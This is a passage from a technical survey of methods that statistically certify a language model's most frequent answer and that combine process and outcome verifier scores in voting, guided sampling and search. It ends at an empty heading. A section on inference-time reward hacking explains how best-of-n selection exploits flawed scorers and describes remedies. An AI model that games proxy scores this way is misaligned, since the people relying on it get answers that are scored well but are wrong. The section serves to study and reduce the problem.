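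CITE tests a target answer chosen before sampling begins. It compares the target with the most frequent rival, using an e-process with a threshold of 3/ε. To rule out a more likely answer that hasn't appeared yet, it also requires a lower bound on the target's probability to exceed an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer. At ε = 0.05, this upper bound is about 12 percent after 50 samples. If the samples are independent, the chance of ever certifying a target that isn't the unique mode is at most ε. The user doesn't need to know the possible answers in advance, and the number of possible answers doesn't affect the bound on the expected sample count.

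Ota and colleagues compared CITE with MMC at ε = 0.05. In a simulation designed to resemble a model's answers, CITE certified the mode in 93 percent of runs with a limit of 512 samples, using 234 on average, while MMC almost never did so even with 2,048. CITE made no false certifications in the simulations and MMC made them in at most 1.4 percent of runs, so the gap in MMC's proof led to few errors there. On science olympiad problems, where the open model gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified roughly twice as often as MMC with 1,024 samples. CITE needed far fewer samples when the answers were concentrated. On emergency-room questions, it certified Qwen3-30B's target answer at least 98 percent of the time, after about 12 samples on average.

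Ota and colleagues give emergency triage as an example of a setting that needs strict error control. There, CITE would limit the chance of misidentifying the urgency score the model gives most often, but not the chance that this score is wrong for the patient. The researchers state that their guarantee is distinct from correctness.

Singh and Chowdhury's method, E-RWSC, doesn't need a pilot or a target. It starts a separate e-process for each answer when that answer first appears, and certifies an answer only if it has a majority. Testing many answers would normally increase the risk of a false certificate, so the threshold is higher for answers that appear later. At an error level of 0.05, it is 40 for the first answer, 120 for the second and 240 for the third. The allowed errors add up to at most 5 percent, however many answers appear. A reward model, which scores each response, helps set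 the size of the bets, and a poor one can slow certification but can't invalidate it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, add a fixed budget and the option to refuse. Their method seeks the mode, which they call the majority. It tracks the gap between the two leading answers, along with a margin of error. If the gap is clearly large, BARS continues until it gets a set number of identical answers in a row, and then returns the overall leader. If the gap is still unclear at a preset point, BARS checks whether the remaining N samples could settle the question. The condition is

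(K − 1) · e^(−Nd²/2) ≤ p*,

where K is the number of possible answers, d is a cautious estimate of the gap and p* is the tolerated error. With K = 10, d = 0.3 and p* = 0.05, BARS needs 116 more samples. If the budget covers them, it spends the whole budget and returns the leader. Otherwise it refuses.

BARS has a certified mode, which requires a known upper limit on the number of possible answers. In this mode, the chance that BARS answers a question with something other than the most frequent answer is at most p* + δ, where δ is the allowed chance that a margin of error fails. This bound covers all questions, including those BARS refuses, so the error rate among answered questions (the selective risk) can be higher. If p* + δ is 10 percent and BARS answers half of the questions, up to 20 percent of its answers could differ from the most frequent answer. Liu and colleagues also bound the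 chance of refusing a question that could have been handled within the budget, but part of that bound must be estimated experimentally.

The tests on language models had only 16 samples per question, too few for the certified mode, so they used a practical mode with narrower margins and no proven guarantee. On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-7B, BARS used about 6.2 samples per question, 22.3 percent fewer than a fixed vote of eight, and gave no answer to 18.8 percent of the questions. On MATH, 82.5 percent of the answers it gave were right, but it left half of the difficult questions unanswered.

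The table summarises what each method certifies. The two middle columns show whether the method can certify the leading answer in the examples above, given enough samples.

| Method | Claim about the answer | 45, 30 and 25% | 30% and fourteen of 5% | Requirement besides independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | It has a majority | No | No | A separate pilot |
| MMC | It beats the runner-up, and all the others combined | Yes | No | A unique mode |
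| CITE | It is the unique mode | Yes | Yes | A target fixed in advance |
| E-RWSC | It has a majority | No | No | None |
| BARS, certified mode | It is the mode | Yes | Yes | A unique mode and a limit on the number of answers |

### One prompt or the model on average

Samples for one prompt are independent if each is generated from the prompt alone. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe confirm that the original certificates remain valid for their own claims in this case. Some systems save computation by reusing the same opening across samples, which makes the samples dependent.

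Suppose 40 percent of the model's openings don't account for the lost cards and always lead to the answer 31, while the rest lead to 33. If each sample starts with a new opening, 31 has a probability of 40 percent, so the betting test certifies it at most 5 percent of the time. If the pilot and all later samples continue from a single opening, they always agree, and the test certifies 31 in 40 percent of cases. The certificate is then correct for that opening but wrong as a claim about the model's answers to the prompt.

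Dependence also arises when someone combines samples from many prompts to judge the model on average. Samples from an easy prompt tend to agree with that prompt's leading answer, while samples from a hard one tend to scatter. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe score each sample +1 if it matches the pilot's choice and −1 if it doesn't, and call the share of the variance that comes from differences between prompts ρ. As evidence about the average over prompts, n samples from one prompt are worth

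n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent samples. With ρ = 0.44, thirty samples are worth only 2.2, and the value can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.3. More samples reduce the uncertainty about this prompt, but they provide no information about how other prompts differ from it. The formula doesn't reduce the evidence for a claim about the prompt itself.

The test drew 30 samples per prompt from Claude Haiku 4.5, using 10 as the pilot and 20 as evidence. On 300 GSM8K prompts, ρ was 0.44 and the average score, or margin, was +0.96, which means about 98 percent of the later samples agreed with the pilot's choice. A claim about one prompt hardly differs here from a claim about the model on average, because both are true on almost every prompt.

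On 150 AIME prompts, ρ was 0.48 and the average margin was −0.15, so the pilot's choice received only about 42 percent of the later votes. The betting test still crossed its threshold on 36 prompts (24 percent). That 24 percent is not an error rate and shouldn't be compared with the 5 percent error level. All 36 prompts had a positive margin in the later samples, and none of the 101 prompts with a zero or negative margin crossed. The 36 certificates don't show that the model usually has a majority answer on AIME. Some of the scatter in the answers may come from unfinished solutions, since responses were limited to 1,024 tokens and the program took the last whole number if it found no stated answer.

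Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe test the claim about the average by updating the evidence once per prompt, using the average score on that prompt. This test never certified the claim in repeated resamplings of the AIME prompts. The paper also shows that, excluding the pilot, a fixed number of samples estimates the average margin most precisely when each sample comes from a different prompt. Its AIME and GSM8K figures measure only differences between prompts. The paper does not measure how strongly a shared opening correlates the samples for a single prompt.

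### From the modal answer to the correct one

None of these certificates shows that the modal answer is correct. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) makes the missing premise explicit by defining a margin Δ as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. If Δ is positive, a vote of b independent samples over at most m possible answers is wrong with a probability of at most

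(m − 1) · e^(−bΔ²/2).

For m = 10, Δ = 0.3 and b = 200, this is 0.1 percent. The votes show the gap between the two leading answers, but determining whether Δ is positive requires knowing the correct answer.

Singh and Chowdhury measured how often certified answers were right. They ran E-RWSC, CITE and MMC on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-3B, an error level of 10 percent and a limit of 512 samples. E-RWSC used an average of 196 samples and certified answers to 65.2 percent of the problems, and 94.5 percent of those answers were right. CITE used an average of 125 samples and certified answers to 85.8 percent of the problems, but only 83.7 percent of those answers were right. MMC used an average of 218 samples, and 88.9 percent of its certified answers were right. If CITE certified every answer that E-RWSC did, only about half of its additional certified answers were right. This is plausible because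 problems where the leading answer lacks a majority are probably harder.

All three methods used the same error level, so it doesn't explain these accuracies. Singh and Chowdhury also checked E-RWSC's certified answers against their frequencies over all 512 samples. Every answer certified at this level had a majority, including the wrong ones, about 18 of 326. With a limit of 24 samples, E-RWSC certified about 53 percent of the problems and was right on 99.2 percent of those. The higher limit produced more certificates but lowered their average accuracy, because E-RWSC was right on about three quarters of the additional problems it certified.

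Questions with known answers can supply the missing premise. One would run the whole procedure on them, with the same settings as in actual use, and count how many certified answers are wrong. This count includes both wrong modes and failures to identify the mode, so ε doesn't need to be added. Accuracy on all questions can't replace the count, because the certified questions tend to be easier.

The source of the questions matters, as with any calibration set. In Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe's tests, the most frequent answer was correct on 97 percent of the GSM8K prompts but only 38 percent of the AIME prompts. If 59 certified answers, drawn independently from the relevant source, are all correct, then with 95 percent confidence fewer than 5 percent of certified answers from that source are wrong. If one is wrong, the same conclusion requires 93 answers in total.

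## Ways to combine step scores, outcome predictions and votes

Votes and verifier scores can favor different answers. Suppose six sampled traces for one problem reach three answers. Three traces give answer A, and a process verifier scores each 0.3. Two give B, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, and one gives C, with a score of 0.9. A plain vote returns A. A verifier-weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer, which gives 0.9 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.9 for C, so it returns B. Picking the highest-scoring trace returns C.

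### How much the scores count

All three rules are settings of one formula. The total for answer a is

T(a) = Σ s^α,

where the sum runs over the scores s of the traces that give that answer. With α = 0, every trace counts as one vote. As α grows, low scores lose weight faster than high ones, until the best trace outweighs all the others.

| α | A | B | C | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
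| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 1.61 | 0.95 | A |
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 0.90 | B |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.81 | B |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.73 | C |

The exponent α should be low for a verifier that is hardly better than chance and high for one that rarely makes mistakes. Because α alone decides the answer here, one should choose it using other problems, before looking at these six traces.

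*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for choosing α = 1. If each score is the probability that its trace is correct, an answer's share of the total score estimates its share of the model's correct traces. In the example, B's share is 1.3/3.1, or 42 percent, and A and C have 29 percent each. These shares are not the probabilities that the answers are right, because an answer that the model gives more often gets a larger share even when its traces have the same scores as the others.

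The scores can't serve as those probabilities either. They average 0.3 for A, 0.65 for B and 0.9 for C, which adds up to 1.85, although at most one answer can be right. Even a well-calibrated outcome head can produce such numbers if it scores each trace without information about the other five. Of all traces that score 0.9, nine in ten may be right, but the share is probably lower among those whose answer differs from the answers of five other samples.

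A hybrid majority vote uses the process verifier only when no answer has more than half of the votes. In the example, A has exactly half, so the rule uses the verifier's scores and returns C, which has the best score. If a seventh trace also gave A, the rule would return A with four of seven votes, whatever the scores. The rule saves computation on problems with a clear majority, but it can't catch self-consistent errors.

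### Two scores for each trace

Suppose an outcome head also scores the six traces. C's trace has sound steps but misreads the question, so it gets a high process score and a low outcome score.

| Trace | Answer | Process score | Outcome score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A | 0.3 each | 0.4 each | 0.35 each |
| 4 | B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 5 | B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| 6 | C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |

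The last column is a weighted average,

s = w · s_outcome + (1 − w) · s_process,

with w = 0.5. Picking the trace with the highest average returns B. An average lets a high score make up for a low one, so a trace with scores of 1.0 and 0.2 gets the same 0.6 as a trace with 0.6 on both.

Capping process scores can keep a wrong answer from being chosen because its steps scored well. Suppose answer C has a process score of 0.9, B has 0.7, and A's traces each have 0.3. A separate check calls an answer incorrect if its outcome score is below 0.5, and this limits the process score of any trace with that answer to 0.3. If C fails the check, its score falls to 0.3 and A's scores stay at 0.3, so the rule returns B. The cap makes a negative verdict decisive, which helps when the verdict is right. If C were correct and the check wrongly rejected it, the rule would still return B, however high C's original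 process score was.

### Averaging the judgements of a reasoning model

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tests the average with w = 0.5. Both scores come from a reasoning model, a language model that writes long deliberations before it answers. As an outcome evaluator, it is a generative verifier that critiques the whole solution and then writes 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The score compares the model's raw preferences, or logits, for these two tokens:

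s = e^ℓ(1) / (e^ℓ(0) + e^ℓ(1)).

As a process evaluator, the same model writes a separate critique of each step, with the earlier steps as context.

In the main experiment, three generators answered questions from seven benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, and the evaluator picked the best of eight solutions to each question. The table gives the percentage of correct picks, averaged over the 21 combinations of generator and benchmark. A single solution was correct 38.2 percent of the time.

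| Evaluator | Outcome score | Process score | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | 51.1 | 50.3 | 52.0 |

Either the process score or the outcome score alone provides most of the gain. Combining them adds 1.4 points over the outcome score alone for the smaller evaluator and 0.9 for the larger one. Both improvements are smaller than the standard deviation across repeated runs of a best-of-eight selection, about 1.8 points, so they could be noise, although it is encouraging that both evaluators improved. The process score also requires about ten extra critiques per solution, because solutions averaged about ten steps.

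The paper attributes the improvement to tie-breaking. An outcome evaluator's scores are often so close to 0 or 1 that they barely separate the solutions it accepts. Suppose two solutions have outcome scores of 0.998 and 0.996 and process scores of 0.4 and 0.9. The first has a higher outcome score by a meaningless 0.002, but the second has a higher average of the two scores, 0.95 to 0.70.

Two further results support this explanation. Accuracy fell when the process score had more than half of the weight, which is consistent with that score being useful mainly for settling ties. A two-stage rule that kept only solutions with an outcome score above 0.99, then picked the one with the highest process score, did about as well as the average. This rule needs less compute because the process evaluator reads only the solutions that pass the first stage.

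The paper's method of combining step scores suits ranking better than certification. It averages the log-odds of the steps, ln(s/(1 − s)), and converts the result back to a probability. (The printed formula omits the logarithm, but the function's name, mean_logit, implies it.) If nine steps score 0.98 and one scores 0.02, the trace gets 0.96, even though the evaluator scored one step as almost certainly wrong. Taking the lowest score instead would give 0.02. The average ranked solutions better than the minimum did for reasoning models, but worse for process verifiers that score steps directly. With the largest process verifier, the solution picked from eight was right 48.2 percent of the time using the minimum and 43.8 percent using the average.

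### Checking a summary of a long trace

The long deliberations of reasoning models are hard to check step by step because they contain abandoned attempts and corrections, so one remedy is to check a summary instead. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* tests whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B can judge its own solutions using the short summary it writes after deliberating. The process evaluator always received the summary, while the outcome evaluator received either the summary or the full deliberation.

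On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, picking the best of eight solutions raised accuracy from 50.0 percent to 73.3 percent when the full deliberation was checked and to 66.7 percent when the summary was checked. The gap between the two methods is only two problems. On AMC 2023, another competition set, checking the summary did slightly better, at 89.2 percent compared with 88.0 percent. These results don't show that either text is better to check.

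A summary can leave out the work that most needs checking. One of the problems depends on the largest amount that coins worth 6, 10 and 15 cents can't make. The deliberation tries the amounts one at a time, while the summary only lists the 15 impossible amounts, the largest being 29. The list is correct, but a verifier that reads only the summary has to redo the search or trust the list. A certificate for the summary's steps also doesn't cover errors in the deliberation.

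### Using the scores while the model writes

In one geometry problem from Fadeeva and colleagues, every trace sampled for the weighted vote was wrong, so no choice among them could have helped. In one trace, the model wrote early on that four equal angles take up half of a circle. The verifier scored that step at only 0.179, but the model had already based the rest of the trace on it.

Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency (VGSC) avoids this by checking each step before the model continues. It uses two scores. V is a process verifier's estimate of the probability that the step is correct, given that the earlier steps are. Q is a future-outcome predictor's estimate of the probability that the model will reach the right answer from there. VGSC writes a trace as follows:

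1. The model proposes a next step.
2. VGSC accepts the step with probability (VQ)^α. If it rejects the step, the model proposes another, up to a limit of C proposals.
3. If VGSC rejects all C proposals, it picks one of them at random, with weights u/(1 − u), where u is the acceptance probability of each.
4. The process repeats until the trace is complete.

VGSC generates N traces independently in this way and takes a plain vote over their final answers. The main experiments used N = 5 and C = 5.

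The table gives invented scores for three possible next steps in the earlier card problem, after a trace has counted the 90 cards and the 32 remaining water cards.

| Proposed step | V | Q | Accepted at α = 1 | Accepted at α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We need the chance of picking a water card" | 0.99 | 0.40 | 40% | 0.01% |
| "The total is now 90 − 8 + 14 = 96" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 86% | 21% |
| "The total is now 90 + 14 = 104" | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5% | Almost never |

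The first step is true, so it has a high V. But it only restates the question, and the model still has to work out the total, which it often gets wrong, so the chance of success stays at about 40 percent. The second step completes the difficult part and raises that chance to 90 percent. Restatements can also reduce the chance of success because they use up part of the trace's length limit, which was 4,096 tokens in these experiments.

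A search that uses only V can get stuck on such steps. One competition problem defines a sequence that starts from a positive integer a, with each later term equal to twice the previous one plus 1. It asks for the largest k such that 2^x − 1 can be prime for every x among the first k terms. The answer is 2. A search guided by V alone wrote out 2a + 1, 4a + 3, 8a + 7 and further terms, reaching the 21st by its eleventh step. The steps Fadeeva and colleagues show from this trace all scored 0.999 or 1.000, but none dealt with prime numbers.

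### What VGSC aims for and how closely it gets there

In theory, VGSC samples from a distribution in which the probability of a complete trace is proportional to

P(trace) · V(trace)^α,

where P is the model's own probability and V(trace) is the product of the step scores. With α = 0, this is the model's ordinary distribution. With α = 1 and an accurate verifier, it is the distribution of the model's traces given that they are correct. In that case, the weighted vote and VGSC have the same target, but the weighted vote corrects for the verifier only after sampling.

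To sample from this distribution exactly, VGSC would need to weight each next step by P · V^α · E[V(rest)^α], where the last factor is an average over all possible continuations. Computing that factor for every proposal would take too many samples, so VGSC replaces it with Q^α. This is a reasonable substitute at α = 1, but it can be far too strict at higher values. Suppose half of the continuations have a verifier score of 1 and the other half have a score of 0. The exact factor is 0.5 for every α, but Q^10 is 0.5^10, or about 0.001.

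Fadeeva and colleagues prove that limiting the number of proposals to C adds only a small error, which shrinks quickly as C grows. The proof assumes that the acceptance probabilities are exact, so it doesn't cover the error from replacing the average with Q^α. With C = 5, VGSC reached the limit, rejecting all five proposals, on 46 percent of steps at α = 1 and 67 percent at α = 10. At the higher setting, it therefore usually chose from a fixed set of five, with a strong preference for the highest-scoring one.

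### Accuracy on five benchmarks

The main test used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with a 7-billion-parameter process verifier for V and a retrained version of that verifier for Q. The benchmarks were two mathematics sets, science questions, common-sense questions and 100 logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Plain vote, 25 traces | Weighted vote, 25 traces | VGSC, α = 10 |
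|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.5 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.7 | 43.6 | 45.0 |
| ScienceQA | 63.4 | 67.0 | 70.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 46.6 | 49.8 | 54.5 |
| Knights & Knaves | 56.0 | 56.2 | 64.5 |
| Average | 56.2 | 59.4 | 63.1 |

All three methods generated about 15,000 tokens per problem, but the verifiers add a lot of computation. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that VGSC needed 6.5 times as much computation as the plain vote and 15 percent more than the weighted vote, assuming that V and Q share most of their computation. The experiments ran V and Q as separate models, so by the same formula VGSC would take almost twice as much computation as the weighted vote.

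VGSC's 3.7-point lead over the weighted vote also depends on how that vote scores a trace. The version in the table multiplies the step scores. Using the lowest step score instead raised the vote's average to 61.1 percent, which reduces VGSC's lead to 2.0 points. Almost all of that improvement came from the logic puzzles.

Part of VGSC's advantage comes from finding right answers more often. In samples of 100 problems from each mathematics set, VGSC at α = 5 produced at least one correct trace for 85 MATH problems and 52 OlympiadBench problems, compared with 80 and 46 under ordinary sampling. The guided traces were also more similar to each other, so a vote among them is less likely to reflect different ways of solving the problem.

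To measure what each score contributes, Fadeeva and colleagues removed one at a time.

| Scores used | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| V alone | 61.0 | 61.8 |
| Q alone | 57.5 | 62.4 |
| V and Q | 61.9 | 63.1 |

At α = 10, using both scores beats V alone by 1.3 points and Q alone by 0.7. These gaps are small. The logic puzzles make up a fifth of the average, so three or four more right answers among those 100 puzzles would raise it by about 0.7 points. The full method's published error margin of 0.3 points covers only repeated runs on the same questions. Changing α from 5 to 10 improved Q alone by 4.9 points, much more than adding the second score did at α = 10. The combination did best at both settings, but the results don't establish which score matters more.

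The choice of model and verifier made a larger difference. The next table gives averages over the same five benchmarks. ReProbe, in the last row, is a pair of small heads, each with about 19 million parameters, that take the generator's hidden states as input.

| Generator and verifier | Plain vote | Weighted vote | VGSC, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 7B verifier | 56.2 | 59.4 | 63.1 |
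| Llama 3.2 3B, 7B verifier | 54.2 | 55.3 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 7B verifier | 67.0 | 70.2 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ReProbe | 55.5 | 55.0 | 54.9 |

With Llama, VGSC had its largest lead but also generated more than twice as many tokens as either vote. With Gemma, it was no better than the weighted vote. With ReProbe, neither use of the scores improved on a plain vote at this setting, though VGSC reached 56.2 percent at α = 20 and used fewer tokens.

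### When the verifier misleads

A high α also amplifies the verifier's mistakes. Fadeeva and colleagues show that if the error in ln V(trace) is at most δ, the probability of any outcome under the guided distribution can shift by up to

tanh(αδ/2).

For δ = 0.1, an error of about 10 percent in V, this worst case is 5 percentage points at α = 1 and 46 at α = 10. A setting that works with one verifier may therefore do harm with another.

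One ScienceQA question is whether the word "pink" belongs on a dictionary page that runs from "parrot" to "property". It does, and a plain vote over three traces gave the right answer by two to one. The verifier scored the two right traces 0.001 and 0.074 and the wrong one 0.416, so the weighted vote chose the wrong answer. VGSC chose it too.

Fadeeva and colleagues blame a verifier poorly suited to the task, but a good process verifier should give low scores to the two traces that reached the right answer, because their reasoning was bad. One contained an argument that "pink" would not be on the page but ended with the answer that it would be. The other's only argument was that the word is common in dictionaries.

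### From choosing an answer to certifying it

The plain vote, the weighted vote and VGSC return an answer to every problem, however weak the evidence. A rule that certifies must be able to refuse. The same signals can form such a rule if an answer has to pass every check:

accept if vote share ≥ t₁, process score ≥ t₂ and outcome score ≥ t₃.

Suppose the rule judges each answer in the six-trace example by its trace with the highest process score, and the thresholds are 60 percent of the votes and 0.8 for both the outcome and process scores. A fails all three checks. B has an outcome score of 0.9, but only a third of the votes and a process score of 0.7. C has a process score of 0.9 but fails the other two checks. The rule accepts none of them, although each wins under at least one of the rules for choosing an answer.

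If all three checks use the same threshold λ, the rule becomes

min(vote share, process score, outcome score) ≥ λ.

This gives each answer a single number: 0.30 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.17 for C. A procedure can then set λ using problems with known answers. Unlike an average, the minimum doesn't let a strong signal compensate for a weak one. But it treats a vote share of 0.8 as equivalent to an outcome score of 0.8, so putting the signals on a common scale first may help.

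If an answer must pass every check to be accepted, adding a check can never increase the number of false accepts. The number falls less when the checks miss the same wrong answers. The selective risk can still rise. Suppose one check accepts 70 right answers and 7 wrong ones, a selective risk of 9 percent. If a second check rejects half of the right answers and none of the wrong ones, 35 right and 7 wrong answers remain, and the selective risk rises to 17 percent.

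The same problem affects error rates for a single check. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* reports false positive rates of 3.8 and 3.5 percent for its process evaluators. Suppose the lower figure means that 3.5 percent of wrong answers pass. If 60 of every 100 answers are wrong and half of the right ones pass, the check accepts about 2 wrong answers and 20 right ones, so the selective risk is close to 10 percent.

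Requiring every step to pass also discards many right answers. The paper examines 90 solutions that reached the right answer but had a step flagged by the smaller process evaluator. The flagged step contained a real error in 44 percent of cases. The rest were false alarms, some involving sound reasoning, some plans or restatements, and 13 percent caused by splitting the text into steps badly. Requiring every step to pass would reject all 90 solutions, and a better process verifier would recover only the false alarms.

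An accept rule can use the answer and vote share from VGSC, but its thresholds must then be set on guided traces too, because guidance changes how often traces agree. Guidance also favours steps with a high V, so a high process score is weaker evidence for a guided trace than for an ordinary one. Five traces are too few for most statistical certificates. The betting test described earlier, for example, needs at least eight agreeing samples after its pilot. With more traces, the test could certify that an answer has a majority under VGSC, but that answer might not be the model's most frequent one without guidance.

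## What happens when scores are used to select, search, retry or train

A score's calibration is measured on a particular kind of trace, usually random samples from a model. A system that picks the highest-scoring trace, steers a search by the score, retries until a check passes or trains on the score ends up with a different kind of trace, so the same score can correspond to a different probability that the answer is correct.

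### Why a selected trace tends to be overrated

In the earlier example, half the questions are easy, with 90 percent of traces right, and half are hard, with 10 percent right. Suppose an outcome head gives a high score to 80 percent of right traces and 10 percent of wrong ones, on both easy and hard questions. The table shows how many of 100 random traces from each kind of question get a high score.

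| Traces | Right, high score | Wrong, high score | Share right among high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on easy questions | 72 | 1 | 99% |
| 100 on hard questions | 8 | 9 | 47% |
| All 200 | 80 | 10 | 89% |

A calibrated head therefore outputs 0.89 for a high-scoring trace. Suppose a system samples 16 traces per question and picks one with a high score. On a hard question, a single trace has a 17 percent chance of scoring high, but the chance that at least one of 16 does is 95 percent. Hard questions account for 19 percent of high-scoring traces drawn at random but almost half of the selected ones, so only 74 percent of the selected traces that score 0.89 are right.

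The overconfidence arises because the 16 traces answer the same question and the head's scores don't reflect how hard that question is. If a head's scores were 0.99 on easy questions and 0.47 on hard ones, they would stay accurate after selection. Real heads probably separate easy from hard questions only partly, which may explain some of the miscalibration that Kim and colleagues found in selected answers.

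### When a larger pool lowers accuracy

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model each candidate's score as its true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate is right, and its quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ. The right candidate has one chance of a lucky score and the wrong ones have n − 1 chances, so the best wrong score overstates the quality behind it by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This bonus equals Δ when the number of candidates is

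n̂ = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²).

For Δ = 2σ this gives about 8 candidates, and for Δ = 3σ about 91, so a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger pool. Dalal and colleagues expect accuracy to fall beyond n̂, but their model doesn't imply that it falls below the accuracy of a single sample. With Δ = 2σ and 16 candidates, about twice n̂, the right candidate still scores highest about 59 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a random pick.

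Accuracy falls as the pool grows only if the very highest scores are misleading. Suppose traces in the lower half of the scores are right 30 percent of the time, those in the next 45 percent are right 80 percent of the time, and those in the top 5 percent are right 40 percent of the time, perhaps because they contain a fluent mistake that raises their scores. A single sample is then right 53 percent of the time. The highest-scoring trace is right 69 percent of the time in a pool of 4, 58 percent in a pool of 16, and 40 percent in a pool of 100, because in a large pool it nearly always comes from the top 5 percent.

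Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study this rise and fall and call the peak the hacking threshold. They also claim that there is never more than one turning point. A score that misleads in two separate ranges can produce more, but where there is a single peak, it is easy to find. They propose three remedies:

- Soft best-of-n picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λs), where s is its score. With scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 and λ = 5, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent.
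- Best-of-Poisson draws the number of candidates at random and returns the best, which leaves only the average number to tune.
- HedgeTune finds the best setting for either method, or for ordinary best-of-n, from a set of responses whose true quality is known.

In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses, the score was wrong only for the top 5 percent. A well-chosen λ raised the true reward by 10 percent over ordinary best-of-n once the pool reached about 50 responses. The experiments used scores for human preference, so they don't show how much these remedies would help when answers are either right or wrong. All of these remedies need some true labels for tuning.

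### Search guided by scores

Beam search repeats the selection at every step. It generates several continuations of each partial trace it has kept, scores them all and keeps the best k. Fadeeva and colleagues ran it with five partial traces and five continuations of each, as a baseline for their own guided sampling method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Single sample | Search by step score | Search by step score, then a vote | Search by future-outcome score |
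|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 80.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 33.6 | 38.5 | 41.1 | 43.8 |
| ScienceQA | 56.0 | 44.8 | 62.1 | 64.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1 | 31.1 | 46.7 | 49.9 |
| Knights & Knaves | 44.2 | 38.0 | 56.6 | 55.0 |

Beam search by step score used about 34 times as many tokens as a single sample but did worse on the three benchmarks outside mathematics. In a smaller test on 100 problems per benchmark, Fadeeva and colleagues raised the number of partial traces and the number of continuations together from 1 to 8. Accuracy began to fall when both numbers reached about 5 on OlympiadBench and about 3 on ScienceQA. Beam search stayed competitive on MATH, whose training problems had supplied the verifier's step labels.

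In the last two columns, voting among the finished traces instead of taking the highest-scoring one raises the average from 46.0 to 57.0 percent for almost the same number of tokens, so much of the loss seems to come from the final pick. Replacing the step score with the future-outcome score raises the average to 58.7 percent. Noise can't be the only problem, because a step score also favours true steps that make no progress.

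Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers in the same search procedure, on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. With a process verifier, widening the search from a single sample to four partial traces raised the accuracy of three models of about 7 billion parameters by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points. With perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is under the model that generated it, the changes were +0.1, −5.4 and −3.9 points. Both declines are less than two standard errors, although those errors include differences between subjects. The results fit the formula for n̂ but don't test it, because Dalal and colleagues inferred n̂ from the accuracies instead of measuring Δ and σ. The widest search they tried used four partial traces, so they didn't find the point where the process verifier stops helping.

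One suggested warning sign is a small gap between the two highest scores, which can be measured without an answer key. When perplexity was used to score reasoning paths on biology questions, the gap was below 0.1 in 44 percent of 2,770 selections. In one of these, a wrong path with a score of −3.041 beat the right path, which scored −3.050.

Even with a good process verifier, search may be no more accurate than picking the highest-scoring complete trace. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and its matching verifier on 23 problem sets. Picking the highest-scoring of eight complete traces gave an average accuracy of 72.7 percent. Beam search reached 71.9 percent, and Monte Carlo tree search, which explores partial traces by completing them and scoring the results, reached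 71.2 percent. Neither differed significantly from best-of-eight, but both generated many more tokens. At least one of the eight traces was right 79.8 percent of the time, so better scores could have led to more correct picks.

The verifier's scores correlated with correctness at about 0.5 near the end of a trace, but at only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Search depends on those earlier scores, whereas best-of-eight needs only the final one. The correlation was also weaker on problem sets outside the verifier's training data. Always following the highest-scoring next step worked no better with 20 proposals per step (71.2 percent) than with 6 (71.6 percent).

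### Checks that fail on the same answers

Requiring an answer to pass several checks helps only to the extent that the checks make different mistakes. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and a process verifier and an outcome head each pass 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones. They err independently on right answers. The table varies how often the outcome head passes a wrong answer that the process verifier has passed.

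| Checks required | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process verifier alone | 63.0 | 3.0 | 4.5% |
| Both, independent errors (10%) | 56.7 | 0.3 | 0.5% |
| Both, shared errors (60%) | 56.7 | 1.8 | 3.1% |

When the outcome head and the process verifier share errors, the outcome head removes only about a third of the risk, and it also rejects 6.3 right answers. Testing the outcome head alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because it still rejects 90 percent of all wrong answers. Finding the problem requires measuring how often the outcome head accepts wrong answers that the process verifier has passed. If the threshold for the combined rule is set using answers that went through both checks, it already accounts for the shared errors. Multiplying the two checks' separate error rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of six.

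### Errors that generators and verifiers share

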